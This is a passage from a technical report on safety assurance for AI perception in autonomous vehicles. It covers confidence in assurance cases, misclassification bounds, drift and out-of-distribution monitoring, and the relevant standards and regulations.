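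Another option is to count how many of a case's defeaters have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains the notation, in which 9|10 means that nine out of ten are resolved. This is easy to calculate, but the remaining defeater could be trivial or could invalidate the whole case. Qualitative methods also require judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the risk that people misuse AI for cyberattacks, points out that practitioners have to set their own thresholds for sufficient evidence.

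Rough numbers can still reveal which doubts matter most. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of the assumptions behind a pmi bound of 0.0001. If the assumptions are false, the network could in the worst case be wrong every time. The probability of misclassifying the next input could then be as high as

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

which is a hundred times the bound. If a separate, simpler argument shows that the pmi can't exceed 1% even when the assumptions are false, the result falls to about 0.02%. A modest claim with secure support can therefore improve a case more than another decimal place in the main estimate.

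### Keeping the vehicle within the assessed profile

A pmi applies to future operation only if the vehicle continues to meet the conditions in its assessed profile, in roughly the same proportions. Operators can use several safeguards to support this side-claim, and each detects different changes:

| Change | ODD exit rule | Monitor for unfamiliar images | Drift detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog becomes thicker than the ODD allows | Detects it if the vehicle can measure visibility | May detect it | Usually too slow to protect the current trip |
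| A new kind of vehicle appears on the roads | Doesn't detect it | May detect it | May detect it once the vehicle is common |
| Rainy nights rise from 5% to 30% of use | Doesn't detect it, because they are inside the ODD | Doesn't detect it, because each image is familiar | Detects it after enough trips |

An ODD exit rule specifies what the vehicle does when it reaches the limit of its permitted conditions, such as slowing down or stopping when visibility falls below a set distance. The vehicle needs a reliable way to measure the condition. If it uses the same camera for perception and for estimating how thick the fog is, fog may cause both to fail together.

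Drift detection compares the conditions in operation with the assessed profile. Suppose the profile assumes murky water on 3% of missions, and the vehicle encounters it on 14 of its first 200. If the profile were right, 14 or more such missions would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the operator should investigate. Smaller changes take many more missions to detect. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 2,000 missions for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%.

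Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile continuously during operation and adding a way to detect sudden changes. If testers have kept separate results for each condition, the assessor can recalculate the pmi with the new weights. In the earlier example, an increase in rainy-night driving from 5% to 30% of use more than triples the pmi, which may then exceed its limit even though the network and its test results have not changed.

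A monitor for unfamiliar images, also called an out-of-distribution monitor, can react immediately. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the network misclassifies 30% of such inputs. These alone cause three errors per 10,000 inputs. A monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs would reduce this to 1.5 per 100,000, provided that it catches the misclassified ones at the same rate as the rest. But if it also flags 1% of familiar images, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds at ten images a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but also delay the response.

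The evidence on such monitors is mixed. In Rainey and colleagues' radar study, detecting unusual images couldn't replace accuracy tests. The TaxiNet guard, which checks for signs of error instead, more than halved the modelled risk of leaving the taxiway but rejected almost a fifth of the images.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines monitoring with a fallback. Several perception models run in parallel, and one monitor excludes any whose output differs too much from the others. A second monitor checks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the vehicle switches to a simpler program that groups laser measurements into shapes, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The vehicle can also make an emergency stop or request help from a remote operator. Aslam and colleagues implemented both monitors on a vehicle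 and report that the monitors were effective in extensive tests.

Comparing several models can reveal a disagreement but not an object that all of them miss. The fallback also needs its own failure estimate. It operates mainly in scenes that the monitor flags as unfamiliar, so results from ordinary scenes may overstate its reliability in use. It also can't perform some tasks, such as determining a traffic light's colour from its shape.

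Monitoring in service can also expose a gap in the original hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly identified cancer but failed to mark all the affected tissue. The developers hadn't recognised this hazard during design, so no estimate of the system's classification errors would have covered it.

### What standards and regulations require

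Current road vehicle standards call for manufacturers to justify their evidence. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the equipment works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a network that misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI components. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims about autonomous vehicles.

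The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 take a similar approach. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, produce a safety case, and carry out monitoring after deployment. A draft guidance document, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers the credibility of simulations and the incidents manufacturers must report, but adds no obligations.

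The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about data and robustness. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the place and setting of use. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It covers errors in ordinary operation and deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples. A pmi for natural conditions could support a claim about ordinary errors, but a claim about attacks needs worst-case tests or proofs. The Act requires developers to state the system's accuracy but doesn't set a minimum.

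These requirements don't apply directly to cars and aircraft that already come under EU approval rules, but legislators have to take them into account when they write rules for those sectors. In response to the Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that aim to maintain the current level of safety in aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

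| Standard or regulation | Main requirement or purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Avoid unreasonable risk from functions that work as designed but are inadequate | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Support safety claims for AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Examine the evidence for an autonomous vehicle's safety | Published |
| UN rules on automated driving | Provide a safety case and monitor vehicles in service | Adopted in June 2026 |
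| EASA specifications | Show that AI used in aviation is trustworthy | Proposed in November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Follow a suitable development process for machine learning in aviation | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Law since 2024, but reaches cars and aircraft through sector rules |

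None of these documents sets a maximum pmi for a perception network, so two manufacturers could follow the same rules with different error limits. The regulator would then have to judge whether each had justified its choice. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, conclude that assurance for autonomous AI systems still has gaps compared with assurance for conventional safety-critical systems, and that combining several extensions to current methods may close some of them.
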